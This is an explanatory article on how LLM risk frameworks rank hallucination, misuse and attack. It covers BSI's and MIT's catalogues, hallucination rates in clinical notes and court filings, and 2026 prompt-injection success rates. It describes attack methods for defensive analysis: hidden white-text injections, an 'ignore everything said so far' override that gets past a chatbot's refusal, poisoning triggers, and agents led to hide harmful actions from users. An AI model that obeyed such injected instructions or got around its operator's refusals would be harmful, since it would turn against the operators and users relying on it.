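# How risk frameworks for language models rank hallucination against misuse and attack

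## Hallucination, misuse and attack as three kinds of risk

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Companies and public authorities use LLMs to summarise documents, answer questions, write code and manage email. LLMs can lead to roughly three kinds of harm, usually called hallucination, misuse and attack. In hallucination, a model produces false statements that nobody wanted. In misuse, a person uses a working model to hurt someone else. In an attack, a person turns a model against those who run it or rely on it. Security agencies, regulators and AI developers disagree about which of these deserves attention first.

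The following hypothetical examples are based on *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of risks from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). In the example of hallucination, an employee asks a model for literature on a subject and gets a list of scientific papers, some of which do not exist. In the example of misuse, a fraudster has a model imitate the writing style of a company's chief executive, then emails the accounts department to request a transfer to a foreign account. In the example of an attack, someone uses white text on the white background of a web page to instruct any model that summarises the page to ask the reader for an email address. A visitor who uses an LLM browser plug-in then gets a summary containing that request, and the attacker collects addresses for later phishing.

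An LLM can produce fluent but false sentences because it generates text by estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, and nothing in that procedure checks the result against the world. Training text always contains some false statements, but the model could still write false sentences if it contained none. A model without access to current data will often invent answers to questions about recent events.

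### The terms

Hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact without anyone intending it. Some frameworks call it confabulation. Alt and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly, for invented information that was in neither the input nor the training data. By their definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The broader definition is better for comparing risks, because the source of an error makes no difference to a person who acts on it.

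Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model with intent to harm. The model is doing its ordinary job, since writing a phishing email takes the same abilities as writing an invitation, so BSI does not count misuse as an attack on AI in the IT security sense.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model, or the system around it, act against the interests of its operator or users. BSI's catalogue covers three families of attack. Poisoning attacks tamper with what the model is built from, such as its training data or learned parameters, sometimes to plant a trigger that produces a chosen wrong response. Evasion attacks manipulate the input to a finished model. Privacy attacks try to recover information the attacker should not have.

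Prompt injection is a type of evasion attack in which the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction. The attacker may type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in an email, web page or document that the model later reads for someone else. Prompt injection works because an LLM handles instructions and the material it is meant to process in the same way.

Data extraction is the recovery of confidential material from a model's training data, its context (the text available to it while answering) or connected stores such as a company database. The target can be another user's chat history or the operator's hidden instructions. Alt and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed even text that had appeared only once or a few times in the training data.

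The remaining terms come from general risk analysis. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. An email assistant that can read messages from strangers and also send messages is a hazard even before anyone has abused it. Risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and it needs a unit because one in a thousand per answer is very different from one in a thousand per year. Severity is how bad the harm would be, whether in money, injury, lost data or the number of people affected. Detectability is how likely somebody is to notice the failure before it does harm. A program crash is easy to notice, but several readers may miss a convincing reference to a paper that does not exist.

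Some definitions of risk don't include likelihood and severity. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. This definition suits a catalogue because a risk can be listed before anyone has measured it, but a list of risks defined this way provides no basis for ranking them.

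### How BSI groups the risks

BSI's catalogue groups risks by origin. In version 1.1, from April 2024, risks R1 to R11 arise in proper use, R12 to R18 from misuse, and R19 to R28 from attacks. Hallucination is R2, in the first group, which also includes biased output, insecure code, dependence on the firm that runs the model, and automation bias, the tendency of users to trust a fluent answer too much.

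These numbers are out of date, though risk registers built on the older version may still use them. The current version, BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025), also covers image and video generators. For this version, Alt and colleagues merged some entries, added others and renumbered nearly everything.

| Group or risk | Version 1.1 (April 2024) | Version 2.0 (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | R1–R11 | R1–R9 |
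| Misuse | R12–R18 | R10–R16 |
| Attacks | R19–R28 | R17–R28 |
| Hallucination | R2 | R4 (with outdated answers and other poor output) |
| Reading text as an instruction | R8 | R3 (with other wrong responses to input) |
| Direct prompt injection | R24 | R26 |
| Indirect prompt injection | R25 | R28 |
| Reconstruction of training data | R19 | R22 |
| Extraction of chats and stored information | R22 | R25 |

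Hallucination has moved from R2 to R4 because Alt and colleagues rearranged the risks within each group to follow the order in which they arise in a model's life, from planning through training to operation. The move is not a demotion, since the catalogue groups risks without ranking them or scoring their likelihood or severity.

Counting entries does not produce a ranking either. The current version has twelve entries in the attack group and nine under proper use, but five of the twelve are different ways to poison a model. Impersonation has its own entry (R11) although it is a special case of producing fake content (R10). A footnote gives its "high relevance" as the reason, and this is one of the few places where the structure of the list reflects a judgement of importance. In the text, hallucinations are "a significant issue" for LLMs, and prompt injection can have very critical consequences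 where a model reads insecure sources, has access to sensitive information and has a channel through which that information can leak. Neither remark ranks one risk above the other.

### Disputable borders

The tendency to read text as an instruction does not fit neatly into one group. In version 1.1, BSI lists it under proper use, as R8. But this weakness makes prompt injection possible, and the entry on indirect prompt injection, in the attack group, refers back to R8 as what attackers exploit. Version 2.0 merges R8 into a broader entry, R3, and keeps it under proper use.

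There is a good argument for leaving R8 under proper use, since the weakness exists without any attacker. A model summarising a web page may come across an ordinary imperative sentence and act on it, making an unwanted purchase or deleting an email if it has the means, with nobody to blame. However, an instruction on an innocent page does damage only by bad luck. A company that adds up its risks group by group could therefore classify the weakness under proper use, judge such accidents to be rare, and underestimate the risk from attackers who write instructions to cause damage. It could also count the same problem twice, because the list includes both R8, which describes a property of the model, and the injection entries, which describe what a person does with that property.

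Remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a computer to run code they choose, is similarly hard to classify. BSI's example is a web application that uses an LLM to turn mathematical questions into program code and then runs the code. An attacker words a question so that the code encrypts the connected database or reveals its contents. BSI classifies this as misuse (R16) because the model is still generating code as usual. But the victim is the operator, and Alt and colleagues note that such cases often involve prompt injection, so under the definitions above it is an attack.

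An attack can also serve misuse. In another BSI example, a user asks a chatbot for an article reporting that, according to scientific studies, domestic cats are dogs. The chatbot refuses because its operator has told it to produce only harmless and factually correct output. The user then tells it to ignore everything said so far, and it writes the article. BSI classes this instruction as an attack (R26), while the article is fake content, which is misuse (R10). If the chatbot had complied with the first request, there would have been misuse but no attack. If a model had made the claim about cats on its own, in answer to an honest question, it would have been a hallucination. One therefore has to know what somebody intended, as well as what the text says, to tell which kind of risk it belongs to.

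### The MIT repository's split by cause

The AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, makes intent an explicit criterion. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified the 1,480 that had enough information by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human or an AI system took the decision or action behind the risk. Intent is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each category also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

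The repository has a second classification, by type of harm, which it calls domains. Applied to hallucination, misuse and attack, the two classifications come out roughly like this:

| Kind of risk | Entity | Intent | Timing | Domain or subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | AI | Unintentional | After deployment | False or misleading information |
| Misuse | Human | Intentional | After deployment | Malicious actors and misuse |
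| Attack on a running model | Human | Intentional | After deployment | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Poisoning of training data | Human | Intentional | Before deployment | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |

Classification by cause clearly separates hallucination from misuse and attacks, but it gives misuse and most attacks identical codes, so only the domains distinguish them. Data extraction still fits in two places, since leaks of sensitive information have their own subdomain under privacy. BSI's R8 would need two codes, because an accidental instruction on a web page is an unintended act of an AI system, while a planted one is an intended act of a human.

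The repository also uses "intentional" more broadly than people usually do when discussing misuse. The term covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so it can include a harm that a firm foresees and accepts for profit, without malice. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably, and they acknowledge that many risks arise from the interaction between people and systems, which a choice between "human" and "AI" simplifies.

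Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded from 74 frameworks, 42% have an AI system as their cause and 38% a human; 35% have an intentional cause and 35% an unintentional one. These percentages count only how many of the listed risks fall into each category. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, so the near-even split is not evidence that accidents and deliberate acts are equally dangerous.

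The numbering here is as unstable as BSI's. The published paper lists fraud and scams as subdomain 4.3, but the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists them as 4.2 and uses 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons. It is therefore safer to cite these categories by name.

### Four things called "prioritising"

If neither catalogue ranks its entries, the ranking must come from elsewhere. People call this ranking "prioritising", a word that covers at least four activities.

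The most familiar way to rank risks is to list them in order. OWASP, a software security foundation, does this in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Fraunhofer AISEC's *GenAI* describes as identifying the most critical security risks. An ordered list doesn't show whether the first risk is slightly worse than the second or a hundred times worse.

Scoring gives each risk a number or grade, usually based on estimates of likelihood and severity. Scores show how far apart risks are and allow ties, but they require estimates that may not exist. Slattery and colleagues say the field still has to produce these estimates for most of the risks they collected.

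An entry threshold determines whether a risk is grave enough to come under a set of rules. A rare catastrophe can meet it when a common but modest harm does not. The threshold does not rank the risks that meet it. BSI applies a loose threshold when it undertakes to cover "the most significant current dangers", but it does not say how it decides which dangers qualify.

How an operator should divide money and working hours depends on the remedies as much as on the risks, because a moderate risk with a cheap fix may rightly come before a grave one that nobody knows how to reduce. Some remedies also help against more than one risk. Alt and colleagues list twenty countermeasures and mark which risks each one helps against. Thirteen help against the entry that contains hallucination, twelve help against indirect prompt injection, and eleven help against both. An operator worried mostly about hallucination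 would therefore start with many of the same measures as one worried mostly about injection. The overlap is less complete than it looks, since the marks do not show how much a measure helps, and "testing" for invented facts is different work from testing for hidden instructions.

BSI advises every organisation to carry out its own risk analysis before it adopts a model, and the catalogue contains a small example. Alt and colleagues used an LLM to help translate their text into English. They considered whether this might expose confidential information, but decided it was not a concern because the document was going onto BSI's public website anyway. They also considered the risk of hallucinated or otherwise incorrect content, so they proofread the translation before publishing it.

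## When a hallucination becomes hazardous

Most false statements from a model hurt nobody. Harm follows only when five conditions all hold: the output is false, the error matters to the task, nobody notices it in time, a person or a program acts on it, and the effect is serious or hard to undo. A wrong year in a birthday speech meets the first condition and usually none of the others. BSI's staff guarded against the third condition when they proofread their machine-assisted translation.

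Since every condition has to hold, the expected number of serious harms is a product:

H = N × P(F) × P(M | F) × P(U | F, M) × P(A | F, M, U) × P(S | F, M, U, A)

N is the number of answers in a given period. F means that an answer is false, M that the error matters, U that nobody notices it before it can do damage, A that someone or something acts on it, and S that the effect is serious or hard to undo. The vertical bar means "given", so P(U | F, M) is the unnoticed share of the false answers that matter. This can differ a lot from the unnoticed share of all false answers. For example, reviewers who catch 90% of misspelt names may catch a much smaller share of wrong drug doses.

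In a hypothetical example of the formula, a company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 1% are false. Of the false answers, 10% are consequential. Reviewers miss 20% of those, and customers act on half of what the reviewers miss.

| Step | Share | Left, with review | Left, without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per day | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| False | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| Consequential | 10% | 10 | 10 |
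| Unnoticed | 20% with review, 100% without | 2 | 10 |
| Acted on | 50% | 1 | 5 |

The result is one harmful act a day with review and five without. This counts acts of any severity, because the table does not estimate how serious they are. If one in a hundred of these acts did serious or lasting damage, the company would cause about four serious harms a year with review and eighteen without.

Halving any factor halves the result. For this company, reviewers who catch 80% of the consequential errors reduce harm as much as a model that hallucinates a fifth as often would without reviewers. But lowering one factor can raise another. Suppose the company installs a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time, and the reviewers, who now see fewer mistakes, relax and begin to miss half of the consequential ones. Of the 50 false answers a day, 5 are then consequential, 2.5 of those go unnoticed, and 1.25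 lead to harmful acts, more than before the upgrade.

The product of probability and severity is also an average, so it doesn't show whether harm is spread out or concentrated. If a document connected to the model contains an outdated dose, a hundred patients may get the same wrong answer in one afternoon, after months without an incident.

### How often the output is false

Published hallucination rates vary so widely that a rate means very little without its task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical text summarization, gives reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for that task.

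The low end matches a result from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 wrote clinical notes from consultation transcripts. Legal research tools hallucinate more often, even those that look up real documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation), according to rates that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compares a single model with several instances working together on advice for stroke patients. The software vendor Respan reports on a different kind of test, in which researchers plant a false medical fact in the prompt and see whether the model accepts it.

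| Source | Task | System | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical notes from consultation transcripts | GPT-4 | 1.47% of sentences |
| UNC Law Library, citing Magesh and colleagues | Legal research | Tools with document retrieval | 17% to 33% |
| *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* | Emergency stroke treatment | Single model; several instances | 33.6%; 20.6% |
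| Respan | Prompts with a planted false fact | GPT-4o; GPT-5 | 53%; 65% |

The rates in the table have different units, so they can't be used to rank the studies. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study were about 29 sentences long, so a rate of 1.47% of sentences comes to 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, or roughly two for every five notes. A clinic would care more about the rate per note, which sounds far worse. The planted-fact test measures how readily a model accepts a false premise, and a model could fail it often while summarising accurate text quite well.

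People also drop the context of numbers when they repeat them. Respan describes the 1.47% as a "production" rate, but it comes largely from mock consultations.

Changing the prompt or workflow can affect the hallucination rate more than changing the model would. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with the same version of GPT-4, 25 notes in each, and mostly varied the prompt and the workflow. With one structured prompt, the 25 notes contained four hallucinations that could have affected a patient's care. When the team tried to make the model more precise by having it first extract a list of facts and then write the note from that list, the count rose to 25. It fell to one with a later prompt, which among other things told the model to write "unknown" where the transcript had no information. The rise to 25 is too large to be luck, but the fall from four to one could easily be luck in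 so small a sample. The fact-list design produced 54 of the study's 191 hallucinated sentences, so the overall rate depends heavily on which experiments are included.

The clinical study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and GPT-5 dates from 2025, so neither figure can replace a measurement on a model released in 2026. Newer models are not necessarily better, since GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor on the planted-fact test. An operator can measure its own system's hallucination rate by having someone check a random sample of real answers. If 300 answers contain no hallucination, the true rate is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a hallucination.

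Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, argues that the hallucination rate cannot fall to zero, citing a mathematical proof from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The proof defines the truth as a function f that assigns one correct output to every possible input, and counts a model as hallucinating if it gives any other output for at least one input. It then lists all the states that a model passes through in training and constructs an f that disagrees with the first state on one input, with the second state on another, and so on. Every state is therefore wrong on at least one input. A variant of the construction makes every state wrong on infinitely many inputs.

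The proof is sound under its own definitions, but it has little bearing on risk. It constructs f only to contradict the model, so it implies nothing about the questions people actually ask or how often the model gets them wrong. Its definition counts even "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. Cossio advises keeping guardrails, external knowledge and human control around any model used in safety-critical decisions. The measured rates support this advice better than the theorem does.

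### Whether the error matters

Asgari and colleagues counted hallucinations and also graded their severity. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The study classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major, more than four times the share in the invented example.

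Fabrication was the most common type, at 43%. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denied something clinically relevant. The team found these the most worrying because a reader who was not at the consultation can't tell which version is true. Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

A tool with a low hallucination rate can be more dangerous than one with a high rate if a larger share of its errors matter. The clinical notes contained a major hallucination in 0.65% of sentences. A hypothetical brainstorming tool that is wrong in 30% of its sentences, with only one error in a hundred making any difference, would produce a consequential error in 0.3% of sentences. That is less than half the rate in the clinical notes, even though the brainstorming tool's overall hallucination rate is twenty times higher.

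In the same study, GPT-4 also made 1,712 omissions. Only 286 of them (16.7%) were major, and from this Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of each individual error, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that tuned its system only to reduce hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors unaddressed.

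All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the starting prompts, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere. They also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes. If that holds up, part of the risk existed before the model was used, and a risk assessment should attribute to the tool only the difference between its errors and the clinicians'.

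Finally, the team graded the major errors by likelihood and consequence, on scales adapted from medical-device safety. The consequence scale runs from minor upset in one patient to the death of several. Likelihood meant how often the error appeared in the generated text, so the grading does not estimate how many doctors would have spotted the error or ignored it before it could harm a patient. Few studies analyse the risk to patients at all. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which did so.

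Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, approaches the same condition from the other side, by leaving truth out of it. He wrote 200 artificial patient questions, such as whether to take extra medication for a blood pressure of 170/100, and put them to three sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family of small language models. Software then searched the answers for phrases on which a patient might act: instructions to start or stop a treatment, warnings against a drug, doses, calls to seek or avoid urgent care, names of high-risk medicines, and overconfident claims. Each phrase has a weight, set by hand, and the score of an answer is

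score = (sum of the weights of all phrases present) / (1 + log(1 + length))

with length counted in tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes. The logarithm keeps long answers from scoring high merely because they are long. Using natural logarithms and an invented total weight of 2, an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.49 and one of 200 tokens scores 0.32.

| Share of answers containing | FLAN-T5-small | FLAN-T5-base | FLAN-T5-large |
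|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment instruction | 13.5% | 2.5% | 31% |
| An urgency cue | 0.5% | 2% | 33.5% |
| A warning against a drug or action | 27.5% | 7% | 3% |

The largest model gave the most instructions and the smallest gave the most prohibitions. Prompts that invited advice on managing a condition raised the scores substantially, so a test with neutral questions would underrate the risk of a product whose users ask for advice. Doshi also ran Phi-3-mini, a small model with a different design, mainly to check that the method worked outside one model family.

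Good advice can also score high. One test question describes chest tightness and shortness of breath that have lasted for hours, and the sensible reply "Go to the emergency room" raises the score. Some of FLAN-T5-large's apparent riskiness may therefore be good triage. Doshi says he measures neither correctness nor outcomes. The score reflects how much would depend on an answer if it were false, which helps to decide which answers a human should check first.

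### Whether anybody notices

Courts keep the best public record of hallucinations that a first reader failed to catch. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. He leaves out allegations, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgement calls.

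The latest exact count comes from the vendor Vaquill AI, which counted 2,184 cases on Charlotin's page in October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. In mid-November, Hicks (2026) wrote in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the total was more than 2,000 and that most cases involve people representing themselves.

The list has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's own page had 1,455 on 17 May 2026. He added about five cases a day between those dates and about the same from then until October, so the pace does not seem to have quickened through most of 2026, though it also depends on how much time he has and how many people send him cases.

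The true number is certainly larger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many hallucinations probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. A search limited to Britain also found more cases there. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had reached 100 by late October, including suspected ones, while Charlotin's worldwide list had 59 from Britain in June.

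Even a complete list would not give a rate or show what share of errors human review catches, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, or how many false citations they remove before filing. In every case on the list, the first check failed and a later one succeeded. The cases do show how review fails, and in several well-documented ones the person responsible had handed the checking back to a model.

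In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned them, they supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In another New York case, described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The court ordered him to explain, and his explanation and his next brief each contained another false citation.

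*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer then undid the benefit of that review by asking Claude to correct the quotations and filing the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

Three rounds of AI review can catch few more errors than one if they all tend to miss the same ones. If each check misses 20% of errors independently of the others, 4% get through two checks and 0.8% get through three. But if all three checks go wrong on the same citations, 20% still get through. Similar models are likely to miss the same errors, and no number of passes replaces looking up the citations in a case-law database. Model-based checking can still help. The system of cooperating instances for stroke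 treatment hallucinated less than the single model, although its rate was still 20.6%.

Citations are easy to look up, so these failures happen mostly because people don't check. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over invented cases and invented paragraphs in real judgments. According to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026), the chamber considered that a "cursory" check of its database would have exposed many of the errors. Because the lawyer had a professional duty to check, the case is good evidence of overreliance, but it is much weaker evidence about people who represent themselves and may not know where to look.

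Checking a clinical note is harder because the conversation it records may survive only in the doctor's memory. Few clinics could match the conditions in Asgari and colleagues' study, where reviewers had taken a course and passed a questionnaire, had the full transcript, and used software that highlighted the closest matching passage for each sentence. Even so, each note needed two doctors, paid £5 each, and a third person to settle any disagreement. At that rate, double review of 10,000 notes a day would cost £100,000 a day, excluding the cost of settling disagreements, so an organisation of that size will check only a sample, or check faster and miss more.

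Readers who know the subject can miss errors too. The bibliography of Doshi's paper on hallucination includes an entry with almost the same title as Asgari and colleagues' study, but with different authors, a different journal and the year 2023. Whatever its origin, a search for the title would have revealed the mistake.

### Acting on it, and undoing the damage

False AI output can get past a court, which is supposed to be the final check. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary restraining order that a federal judge in Mississippi issued against a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, invented passages of the law and relied on declarations from fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical and said they had not affected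 his core reasoning. In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, vacated the preliminary injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. The hallucinations were not its only reason, because it also accused the district court of ignoring governing law. It is not known whether the judge would have ruled differently without the false material.

An appeal can reverse an order, which limits the damage. Very similar errors elsewhere have had very different consequences. The Louisiana judge fined the lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the reporters that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. In the New York case with 14 invented citations, the client lost by default judgment. The outcome was so severe because of the lawyer's conduct after the court had warned him, not because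 the invented cases were worse than those in other filings. Much of the harm fell on the client, who had not written the brief.

A hallucination that is discovered late can also do harm. The European Court of Human Rights spent considerable time checking the Romanian lawyer's submissions and corresponding about them, and counted this as harm to the administration of justice. In the formula, "unnoticed" therefore has to mean unnoticed before the damage begins, because an error that a judge catches after filing has already taken up other people's time.

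An agent calls tools itself, so unless the operator adds an approval step, nobody reads its output before it takes effect. In the invented company, replacing the customers with an agent that carries out every answer raises the unnoticed share and the acted-on share to 100%. The ten consequential errors a day then become ten harmful acts, compared with five when people acted without review and one when reviewers checked the answers first, even though the hallucination rate is the same. OWASP's misinformation category also covers wrong output that influences actions as well as decisions.

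Agents also work in steps, and later steps may build on a false belief introduced earlier. If each step has an independent 1% chance of introducing a false belief, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one. An agent asked to free disk space might wrongly conclude that a backup exists and delete the originals. In a chat window, the user could have checked the same false claim before acting on it. A coding agent that invents the name of a software package may install whatever an attacker has published under that name.

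An operator can stop a hallucination from causing harm without making the model more truthful. Ordinary software can list the backup files before it allows a deletion, so the check doesn't depend on the model's output. The operator can also keep deleted files in a recoverable folder for thirty days. Finally, the operator can let the agent take reversible steps freely but require a person's approval for payments, outgoing messages and permanent deletions. This keeps the requests few enough for that person to read each one.

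## How likely harm is when someone is trying to cause it

A hallucination rate describes ordinary use. If 1% of this month's answers are false, about 1% of next month's should be, provided the model and the questions stay much the same. An attack success rate is the share of hostile attempts that work. It doesn't measure how often people attack, and it applies only to attackers as skilled, knowledgeable and patient as those in the test. Ordinary errors occur on trivial and important questions alike, whereas an attacker picks the target, tries again after a failure and changes approach when a defence blocks the attempt.

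Some analysts use the success rate as a likelihood anyway. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, from the security vendor Snyk, treats attack success rates as an "empirical stand-in for likelihood". That works for comparing two models under the same attack, but a company estimating its yearly risk also needs the number of attempts per year.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, estimate likelihood from how easily an attacker could complete a whole attack path, such as getting into a healthcare assistant and then reaching patient records. A successful injection is one step on that path. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a document in front of the model, and the injection in it works 5% of the time, the path succeeds 0.5% of the time. Their scores measure how easy an attack would be, but harm also depends on whether anyone attempts it.

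### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, all of k = 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through. Ten attempts would give a 9.6% chance, and 300 would give 95%. If a better defence reduces p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same 63% chance. Writing that many by hand is a serious obstacle, but a program that generates them makes it much smaller.

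The formula also applies to hallucinations. If 1% of answers are false, a set of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one false answer. But the harm from errors adds up over many answers, so the average number of harmful errors matters more than the chance of at least one. A thief who wants a customer database, by contrast, needs only one success in a hundred attempts, and the 99 failures may have taken almost no effort.

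Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on a model from late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has broken only 43% of them, because many of the later attempts are made on targets that can't be broken.

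Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker succeeds 1% of the time in the first 50 attempts and 3% of the time in the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 87%, compared with 63% for someone who never improves. The formula can therefore err in either direction, so a one-attempt rate is a poor substitute for testing as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

In Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, between 15% and 50% of attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. An attacker can practise on one company's agent and then use the attacks that worked on another's, so even the first attempt against the second company may be well tested.

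An operator can sometimes limit k, for instance by suspending an account after several suspicious messages. This helps less against indirect injection, since an attacker can email the text to a thousand people without having an account.

### Prompt injection rates for 2026 models

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, their own reports on how a model performed in testing. VentureBeat reports figures from the card for Claude Opus 4.6 and covers Opus 4.8 in a later article. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Opus 5's results on a benchmark that includes rival models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results that Gray Swan published itself. Gray Swan says it funded the work independently of the developers.

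| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| The same, with added safeguards | – | 57.1% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | – | VentureBeat |
| The same, with added safeguards | 2.09% | – | VentureBeat |
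| Claude Opus 4.8, injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, injection benchmark | – | 16.5% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, injection benchmark | – | 20.0% in 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | – | 2.3% in 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | – | 94.3% in 15 | iAfrica |

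Whether an attack succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attackers succeeded against it in a graphical one. In coding, the attack success rate was 7.03% for Opus 4.8, compared with 0% for its predecessor. The newer model may not be weaker, because a stronger attacking tool or harder scenarios would also raise the rate. Comparisons are most reliable between models that faced the same test. On the injection benchmark, for example, attackers were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

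The attacker's strength also makes a large difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Gray Swan test of strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, about nine times the contest rate. Some of that gap may come from the contest's different scenarios and its requirement that attacks be concealed, but the contest rate is also an average over all participants, including beginners.

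Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how much success can vary within such a crowd. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, had any success. An average over all participants therefore understates the danger from the most successful ones, who are the ones a bank should worry about.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. Their participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker usually knows less. This difference in information supports their claim, but the bound doesn't cover attackers who are more capable than the participants.

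Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested automated attackers of this kind at Google DeepMind. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from human contests succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that these tests can no longer measure much improvement. But when Kurakin and colleagues let AI agents search for new attacks together, even models that had looked robust followed the injected instructions, and resistance fell as the attackers became more capable.

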